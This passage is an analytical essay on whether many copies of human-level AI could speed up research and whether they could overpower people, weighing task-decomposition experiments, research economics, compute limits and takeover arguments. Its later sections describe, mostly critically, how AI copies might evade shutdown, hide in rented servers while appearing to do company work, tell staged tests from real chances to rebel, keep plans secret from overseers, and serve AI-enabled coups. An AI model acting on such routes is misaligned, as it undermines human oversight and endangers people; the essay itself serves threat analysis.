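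Ought later used trees to judge arguments. In an experiment it published in January 2020, each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the false arguments because one step was implausible. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, so the method wasn't yet reliable even for short arguments.

In 2022 Wentworth cited Ought's results as evidence against relying on this kind of division. He accepts that some work divides well, such as assembly line work. But he argues that a general method has to divide every part of a problem, and then every part of those parts, so a single piece that nobody can divide stops it. A defender of the approach replied that Ought had never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises without special tools, and had planned to use much larger trees and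 automate some of the work.

Wentworth also cited the trouble companies have coordinating their staff. Wei Dai, another critic of HCH, thought this comparison unfair because many of the inefficiencies economists describe arise when people want different things, whereas copies of one person would mostly want the same things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had many coordination problems. Someone still had to find out what each piece of work was worth and who had caused a mistake.

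Christiano and colleagues also answer that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, training can still pass the gain on to the next version of X. If every round added 10% and distillation lost nothing, 25 rounds would multiply performance by about eleven. The copies can also work one after another, so the job can be serial. But this all depends on distillation. Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that a finished system even ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly be useless in practice.

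Ought's experiments are weak evidence for either side. They show that ten minutes is very little time when workers must spend part of it reading earlier work, and that one undetected mistake can waste the work of everyone who follows.

### Tests with models

In 2021 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, which were far too long for the model to read at once. Software cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups, repeating this until one remained. People could judge each step without reading the book. The training used human examples and reinforcement learning from human judgements, so the result is only indirect evidence of what a pure imitator could do.

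OpenAI tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, similar to the average human summary, and about 15% scored 5. Most were clearly worse than what people wrote, and they often read like lists of events. Part of the problem comes from dividing the work. Whoever summarises chapter 2 of a detective novel doesn't know that the gardener is the murderer, and may leave him out.

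In the book project, the software always divided a book in the same way, so the model didn't have to plan. Meyerson and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which language models choose the division themselves. The models propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and vote on the proposals in separate calls, repeating this until the pieces are small enough to solve. The researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers promising. This is a step towards what Christiano had in mind, but the method of long multiplication appears many times in every model's training data.

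The C compiler that sixteen copies of Claude wrote in 2026 comes closer to real work, and in some ways it was a successful relay. Each session began with only the code and notes from earlier ones. At Dean's rate, a session averaged the equivalent of about ten times as much human thinking as a turn in Ought's relay. When a copy introduced a mistake, the tests could catch it, so finding it didn't depend on a later worker happening to notice it, as it did in the 41-player relay.

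But it was an easier test of Christiano's idea than Relay in one respect, because every agent knew the goal and could see any part of the code. Carlini also found a way to divide the work when the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. And the agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, so a capped imitator might have needed more sessions or more help.

### Which predictions have held up

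Christiano's basic assumption was that several coordinated copies of a model can do better than one, even if each sees only a small part of the work. The compiler and the Towers of Hanoi both support this. In the Towers of Hanoi, organisation helped more than better individual thinking. A small model completed a puzzle of a million moves, although no single call was expected to be perfect, while much stronger models working alone failed on far shorter versions.

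Yudkowsky can point out that people supplied the difficult ideas in each of these successes. Researchers wrote the rules for dividing the puzzles in 2018 and gave MAKER its strategy, and Carlini's agents were building a kind of program that textbooks describe in detail. His example remains unanswered because none of the tests had short-lived workers discover a concept that takes longer than one working life to learn.

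It would be hard to run his experiment on today's models, because their training data already covers Hessian-free optimisation. Researchers would have to train a model on text without calculus and see whether a tree of its copies could invent calculus. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether Christiano's guess about general relativity is close.

The missing experiment matters less for a capped imitator, though. Yudkowsky's workers begin each day with arithmetic, but an imitation of an expert can use calculus, and anything else the expert knows, from its first minute. The one-day limit becomes serious only when a project needs a new idea that an expert couldn't learn from good notes in the time available. General relativity was probably such an idea in 1915, but most engineering doesn't need one.

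## How speed and numbers turn into research output

Even when a job needs no idea as new as general relativity, 10,000 times as many researchers don't make discoveries 10,000 times as fast. Some of them try the same thing at the same time, and others wait for a result that a colleague has to produce first. Growth economists describe this with an idea-production function, an equation that relates the number of researchers to the rate at which knowledge grows. A widely used version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

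new knowledge per year = constant × (researchers)^λ × (existing knowledge)^φ

The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work, and lower the more they do. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers produce 100 times the output. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to knowledge each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

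Economists often measure knowledge in AI research by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. For models at the level of GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. If λ is 0.5, these growth rates imply that φ is also 0.5.

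Suppose the workforce then grows 10,000-fold overnight and stays at that size. Progress is 100 times faster at first, so the first hundredfold gain in efficiency takes two months instead of four years. But each new gain is harder to find, so the next hundredfold gain takes about twenty months, and by the end progress has slowed to its old pace.

Unlike people, AI researchers can increase their numbers by making their software more efficient, because the same chips can then run more copies. If every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of copies, the extra copies in this example exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress then stays 100 times faster, and efficiency triples every four days. Progress would keep accelerating if the exponents were slightly higher, and would gradually slow down if they were slightly lower.

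Whitfill and Wu (2025) use a model of this kind in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The model suits the capped imitator well because its AI researchers can grow in number without getting smarter. However, no real laboratory would triple its efficiency every four days, since many experiments take longer than that to run.

### Faster researchers and extra researchers

Adding researchers causes more duplicated work than speeding them up. If a whole laboratory thinks and talks 100 times faster, it gets through a year of discussion in under four days, and its members duplicate no more of each other's work than before. Output therefore rises in proportion to speed, but only in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies at human speed produce 100 times as much as one human researcher. A hundred copies at 100 times human speed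 do the same amount of thinking but produce 1,000 times as much as that researcher.

This affects how best to use Dean's 1,000 chips, which can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. The table compares the output of each arrangement with that of one person, assuming the copies never wait for an experiment.

| Use of 1,000 chips | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 copies at 4 times human speed | 2,600 | 190 |
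| 75,000 copies at 20 times human speed | 5,500 | 580 |
| 1,000 copies at 117 times human speed | 3,700 | 930 |

When duplication is high (λ = 0.3), the fastest arrangement produces the most, although it does less than a tenth as much thinking as either of the others.

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), two researchers who study how AI might develop, combine speed and numbers in a thought experiment about three companies. Its figures, from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, are:

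| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

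AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. In one calendar year they get 50 subjective years to work, but in each of those years they have only a fiftieth of NormalCorp's computing power.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks to match everything SlowCorp achieves. That would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive over its year. He argues that if slow researchers would be so much less productive, fast ones should have a similar advantage. He expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times.

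He discounts the extra staff heavily. With an exponent of 0.7, the fivefold increase from 800 to 4,000 people counts as about threefold. The fiftyfold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 also counts as about threefold, because he lowers the exponent to 0.3. So AutomatedCorp's larger staff helps it much less than its speed does.

Greenblatt assumes a staff as good as the world's 100 best researchers, which is within the quality ceiling. But Greenblatt also assumes that the copies' ideas vary as much as a human group's. That is optimistic for copies of a single imitator, because they share the same misconceptions and favour the same answers.

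The two jumps may not be equally large. Greenblatt acknowledges that a week is an awkwardly short time for people to do research, so SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that have little to do with thinking speed. Companies also balance what they spend on staff and computing, so a large cut in either may hurt more than a large increase would help. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses nearly all his water loses most of his crop, but a hundred times more water than he needs wouldn't help him much.

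Greenblatt doubts that AI research has any such natural balance, because the computing power available for it grew more than ten-millionfold in about twelve years and researchers kept finding uses for it. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do. They could argue just as confidently that faster thinking would hardly help them, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp. This is a good reply to anyone who just assumes that human speed is about right, but not to someone with evidence that experiments already hold AI research back.

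### The limit set by experiments

How much a shortage of computing matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per employee, the elasticity between labour and computing is 2.

If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Researchers might, for example, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. When thinking and computing have equal weight and the supply of chips stays the same, the usual formula is

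speed of progress = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is the amount of thinking compared with today and ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L.

| Elasticity | Speed with 10,000 times the thinking | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 15 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 36 times | 1,024 times |
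| 1 | 100 times | no maximum |

Writers at Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of researchers could speed it up only about sixfold. Tom Davidson answered them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

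Davidson's simplest objection is that the economists' data come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the formula on 10,000-fold changes. The data also cover firms that hired more workers, but not firms whose workers began to think faster or all became as good as the best one. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising every employee from the median level to the top level would make progress six times faster. Capped imitators could provide that gain without exceeding the ceiling, since a company could make every copy imitate its best researcher.

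Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments more than they need computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and those models keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet progress did not slow down.

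He concludes that the maximum speed is probably more than 30 times today's. Even so, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

Whitfill and Wu later tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years, and compared computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. As computing became cheaper, companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no maximum speed.

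But the largest models grew so quickly in those years that nearly full-size experiments became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments of that size.

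Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of nearly full-size experiments each year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

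The disagreement is largely about how much small experiments reveal about large models. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak for the method to show any effect. Greenblatt replies that a company could aim for a smaller final model. Training with a thousandth of the computing power would set the company back by a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which much faster research could soon recover.

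His reply is strongest when the goal is to run capped copies with less compute. Their quality stays the same, so each gain in efficiency means a full-size test of the next idea takes less compute too. The reply is weaker when the goal is a model more capable than any before it, because researchers then have to find out what happens at sizes nobody has tried.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

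Even the sceptics' sixfold limit would allow six years of software progress in one, so a shortage of experiments doesn't show that transformative work needs better than human thinking. The economy also depends on more than research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and 50% to capital deepening, which is giving each worker more equipment, buildings and other capital. Capped copies might therefore change the economy more by doing ordinary jobs and paying for new factories than by making discoveries. Most of those jobs need no more than human quality, though many also involve physical work.

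### What AI companies' own research shows

Anthropic and OpenAI now use many copies of their models in their research. Both companies train these models with reinforcement learning, so the results are better evidence of how adding many workers affects research than of the capped imitator's ability.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

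Research output has risen much less than the amount of code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that such surveys are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress.

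Anthropic's agents still depend on people for direction. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar results. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Even if an agent's day were as productive as a researcher's, the workforce would be only about four times as large, which at λ = 0.5 would double output. An agent's day is probably less productive than that, since people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up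 only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's researchers are also adding code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation have. As agents do more of the work, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks hold back the rest. According to Anthropic, people are still better than its models at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

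Agents do much better when someone has already chosen the goal and a way to score progress. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

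Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. At each one, it asked a model to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall.

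### Whether progress feeds on itself

A fast workforce would matter far more if its discoveries made the next round of research faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research has reached the point where it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained per unit of efficiency)

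If the product of the three quantities is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. They put the first quantity at 1, since efficiency and effort have grown at about the same rate. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the third quantity at 6.5. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

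Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold rise, so even this generous estimate falls well short. Cunningham and colleagues think, however, that the gain per point is increasing.

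This calculation does not apply directly to the capped imitator, because the loop depends on models becoming more capable. Under a hard ceiling, better algorithms could let the same chips run more copies, but could not make those copies more capable. The loop would then work only by increasing the number of copies, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Greater efficiency produces more AI research from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. All the tasks are necessary, so if people still have to do some of them, adding copies to do the rest eventually contributes very little.

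An AI copy that could do everything an expert researcher does would leave no research tasks for people, even if it were no better than the expert. But if the copy only imitated the expert and could not learn a new subject, people would still have to do some of the tasks, and their speed would limit how fast the research went.

Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated all the computing in that stage, training would still use half as much as before, and the gains would stop there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, so early gains might be rapid and then fade. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence as insufficient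 for forecasting how automated AI research will develop.

### How capped researchers could remove the cap

Researchers can build systems that outperform them. The people who created AlphaZero, for example, could not have beaten it at Go. Likewise, copies capped at human ability could design a system that thinks better than any expert, as long as people of that ability could design one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and argues that AI systems may soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors by themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in AI's abilities that might follow.

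The easiest route might need no new discovery. Companies already add reinforcement learning to imitators, and they could use capped copies to write the training tasks, run the experiments and fix the faults. Agents were already good at this kind of work in 2026. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But nobody knows whether reinforcement learning can make models better than the best people in fields that, unlike Go, have no clear winner.

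If it can't, somebody will have to invent a better way for machines to learn. In another essay, Forethought argues that if AI researchers in a data centre designed an algorithm that could learn from few examples, it would very likely work on real-world tasks too. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecast that automated AI engineers would overcome every remaining obstacle to automating everything else.

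Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated researchers might keep improving test scores without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. Byrnes's argument raises a similar concern, because an imitative model with frozen weights that can't master a new subject would struggle most with inventions that require mastering one. But Cunningham and colleagues also note that a system built to improve test scores might still find a breakthrough in learning, such as a method for updating a model's weights during use.

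The copies could also help a human researcher make the breakthrough. A researcher with a promising idea could have thousands of copies build and test every reasonable variation of it, then use the results to improve the idea. This avoids Byrnes's objection because the person does the learning that the copies can't. It would be slower than full automation because the person still thinks at human speed, but it could be much faster than research without the copies.

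Suppose researchers at today's pace would need twenty years to remove the ceiling. The fivefold speed-up in the table for an elasticity of 0.71 would shorten that to four years, and Greenblatt's twentyfold speed-up to one. How long the ceiling would last therefore depends heavily on which side of the dispute about experiments is right. A company could still keep the ceiling in place by refusing to train a successor, but competitors with similar copies would have strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

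## Whether numbers and speed alone could overpower people

Karnofsky argues that AI copies of human quality could overpower people. If he is right, it hardly matters how long AI stays at that level. In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, he defines defeat as AI systems killing people, enslaving them or forcibly containing them, so putting people out of work or spreading misinformation doesn't count. He went further the following year, telling Wiblin and Harris (2023) in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* that one can make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that no AI will ever be smarter than a human.

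### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. There are hundreds of millions of them soon after the first one exists, and their number keeps growing.
3. They earn money, rent more chips and run more copies on each chip, until their economy is at least as big as the human one.
4. They work together to overthrow humanity.

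Karnofsky argues that AI systems could have the population and resources to overpower people, and he takes their skill as given. He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate against them, so his conclusion is about who would win such a war, not how likely one is. He thinks this is still worth knowing because very few of the things people own could end civilisation if they tried.

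The population is the best supported of the premises, although the chips it would run on belong to many companies in several countries.

Whether the copies could acquire the resources they need is less certain. A good trader makes money by noticing what others have missed. A million copies of that trader would notice the same things, so the last copy would earn far less than the first. Their earnings would also belong to the company that runs them. To spend the money on their own plans, the copies would have to steal it or find people willing to hold it for them.

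Part of fighting a war well is learning from the opponent. If Byrnes is right that an imitator with frozen weights can't master a new subject, people who kept changing their defences would have an advantage over the copies, at least until the copies found a way to update their own weights.

### Bodies, rivals and warning signs

Karnofsky expects AI systems without bodies to pay, persuade or threaten people who have them, and to operate robots and weapons remotely. This is convincing for the early stages of a takeover, since many people already work for employers they have never met. It is less convincing for later stages, because chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and people run the power stations and chip factories. Copies that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. They could still win in Karnofsky's sense by forcing people to keep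 working, but they would then depend on millions of workers with strong reasons to sabotage them.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each can keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if AI systems everywhere side with one another against people, because humanity would then face the combined strength of all of them. His reply depends on his assumption that they coordinate. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, where he doesn't assume this, he describes a good outcome in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals today. The same number of copies could therefore defeat humanity or protect it, depending on how many take each side.

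Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs but doubts that they could stop a takeover in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. He expects hostile copies to behave well until they have such a chance, apart from scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI.

The comparison with revolutions leaves out that a company, unlike a government with its citizens, can give the same model thousands of staged opportunities to rebel. If one copy in a thousand would rebel, a test of 5,000 copies has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. The test fails if the copies can tell a staged opportunity from a real one, and a copy may behave well in a test because it thinks it could not win.

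### Whether people could switch the copies off

The copies run on servers that people can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population would find a way around it. He imagines the copies first acquiring an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers without interference. Human allies might rent it under their own names, or the copies might use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could earn money, recruit more allies and acquire weapons until governments hesitated to attack them.

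The GB300 benchmark described earlier gives an idea of how many copies could hide. If a copy of human quality needed no more hardware than the agents in that test, a fairly small data centre drawing 10 megawatts could run about 900,000 copies on 16,000 chips, a workforce larger than most armies. But Karnofsky's 300 million copies would draw 3.3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. They would also need 5.2 million chips, more than three times Epoch AI's count of GB300s at the end of 2025. A population that rivals humanity's would therefore have to run mostly in large, well-known data centres, where people could cut the power.

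If copies did much of the work in hospitals, banks and electricity grids, people might not dare to switch them all off, because that would itself be a disaster. A government would first have to be very sure of the threat, so the copies could avoid a shutdown just by keeping it unsure. Karnofsky expects the threat to remain ambiguous for a long time, even after people know that some AI systems are gathering resources and acting unethically.

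He also considers a world where people run very few copies as a precaution. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computers could run AI but would be doing other things. A single escaped copy could rent some of them through a human ally, earn money and multiply, with few rivals for the computers. From outside, the operation might look like an investment firm renting servers. The danger depends largely on whether the companies that rent out computers check what their biggest customers run on them.

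### What speed adds

Speed helps most before anyone has noticed an attack. While a security team sleeps for eight hours, a copy running at 20 times human speed does 160 hours of thinking, equal to four 40-hour work weeks. If officials need two days to agree to shut down a data centre, a copy at 100 times human speed has 200 subjective days to prepare. Fast copies can also hold long discussions between one human message and the next, so they could settle their disagreements while people were still arranging a meeting.

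These advantages are largest in contests that take place on computers, such as breaking into networks or defending them. They shrink when a contest depends on physical things. If a factory takes a year to build, people have a year to discover it, however fast its owners think. By the logic of Amdahl's formula, faster thinking would shorten the planning of a war much more than the fighting.

People also don't have to think as fast as their opponent if they prepare in advance. A circuit breaker cuts the current without waiting for an electrician. Operators could likewise set limits on what copies may do and have simple software stop any copy that exceeds them. Vinge's slow-thinking jailers are vulnerable to their prisoner only if they listen to his advice and are free to unlock the door. But the limits would have to contain no mistakes that the copies could find, and the copies would have far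 more time to look than the people who set the limits.

On a fixed set of chips, running copies faster means running fewer of them, so a hostile population might run a few very fast copies to react to events and many slower ones to do the work. Its opponents could do the same with any copies that stayed on their side.

### Small groups that conquered large societies

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, thinks people overestimate how much strength a takeover needs. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three conquerors who were hugely outnumbered and no more intelligent than their opponents.

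Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had several million people, but he and his allies captured its capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

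Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He guesses that the strategy and diplomacy came from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had already conquered other places and their opponents had never dealt with such invaders. The conquerors won despite knowing little about the places they invaded and despite fighting among themselves. Cortés had to interrupt his campaign to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with advantages like the conquerors' might take over without godlike technology or irresistible persuasion.

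A commenter objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox killed an Inca emperor and his successor, which led to a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. He also reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that further reading left his overall opinion unchanged, and he points out that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic.

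However, Afonso's success looks the least like a takeover. He took only ports, and the two men who conquered whole empires had help from disease that he did not. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the weak*, argues that Europeans of that period had no general military superiority, deferred to strong states in Asia and Africa, and dominated the sea mainly because those states took little interest in it. A review of the book, StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, describes most of their gains on those continents as small coastal footholds.

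Cortés also relied on native allies. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls the story that he won with 500 men a myth. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave the Spanish tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that finally attacked the capital. Publishers Weekly's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war among the native peoples.

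Kokotajlo agrees that diplomacy was decisive, and he thinks this makes the cases more relevant to AI. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers, rather than a war between people and robots. Tlaxcala's experience fits this story. Carballo explains that a victorious city-state in the region normally taxed the others and let them run their own affairs, so Spain's allies did not expect direct rule. They spent the rest of the century trying to keep some of their autonomy.

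These cases support Karnofsky's claim that a conqueror doesn't need better thoughts than everyone else. They are weaker evidence that copies of an AI would win. Cortés brought his own weapons and could live off the land, while copies depend on chips and electricity that their opponents control. The Aztecs had also never seen a Spaniard, whereas the people who train a model can study it for months before giving it any power. Experience may also have been the conquerors' main advantage, and a model trained to imitate people would have no more experience of conquest than the people it learned from.

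### A few people with a loyal workforce

Someone who lawfully controls copies of an AI doesn't need to hide them or find them a headquarters. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* warns that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use a workforce of AI systems to seize power.

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal only to him would not face such refusals. Forethought also warns that a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

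Forethought is mainly concerned with AI that equals or surpasses top experts at skills such as strategy and hacking. But a leader who only wants to replace reluctant people needs AI only as good as those people. A million capped copies could read a country's messages, run its ministries and plan arrests, but they could not make the arrests. Until robots and drones can do most of a soldier's work, the leader still needs enough soldiers and police officers on his side, though probably fewer than before.

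This route also avoids the hardest premise in Karnofsky's argument, that the copies would form a shared aim, because their owner gives them one. Cohen's contented, obedient imitators are no protection here, because an owner planning a coup would want such workers. A faithful imitation of a conscientious person might refuse, but the owner could choose to imitate someone more obedient. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he would still work on AI full time if he knew that every system would do exactly what people wanted, partly because the person in charge might have very bad values.

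The two dangers could also combine. A commenter on the report argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI would make it very easy for disloyal systems to take power for themselves. The leader would have to trust the systems with weapons and official posts, and he couldn't easily have people watch them because he'd be trying to do without people.

A balance of power is a better defence against a coup than against a united population of AI systems. Copies that obey rival companies, courts, parliaments and army units have no reason to support one leader. This defence fails if one group gets far more copies than everyone else, or if a single company supplies the copies on every side and has given them all a secret loyalty.

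### Whether copies would work together

Without a human leader, the outcome depends on whether the copies could agree to act against people and stay united. On this, Karnofsky mentions only that they would have plenty of ways to communicate, such as email. Human rebels can also communicate, by telephone for example, but agreeing and staying united are harder.

Copies of one model have advantages that human rebels lack. They have the same weights, so they tend to have the same aims and find the same arguments convincing. A copy deciding whether to join a rebellion can reasonably expect other copies in its position to decide the same way, which removes much of the fear of acting alone. Copies can also give one another complete notes on their work, and they have no families to threaten. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to take over even while they compete fiercely with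 one another, as the conquistadors did.

Copies with the same character wouldn't always cooperate, however. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the money for themselves. A faithful imitation of a person would presumably have that person's jealousy and distrust, and its training data would contain no example of anyone cooperating with a copy of himself. The copies would also work for different customers under different instructions. Wentworth's startups had trouble coordinating 20 people who shared a goal, and a rebellion would have to coordinate millions of copies in secret.

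The plan gets harder to keep secret as more copies learn of it. Suppose each copy that knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it to a person. If 1,000 copies know, the plan has a 90% chance of staying secret. If 100,000 know, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that each copy decides independently. If something in their shared weights prevents every copy from reporting, telling more copies doesn't increase the risk that one will report the plan.

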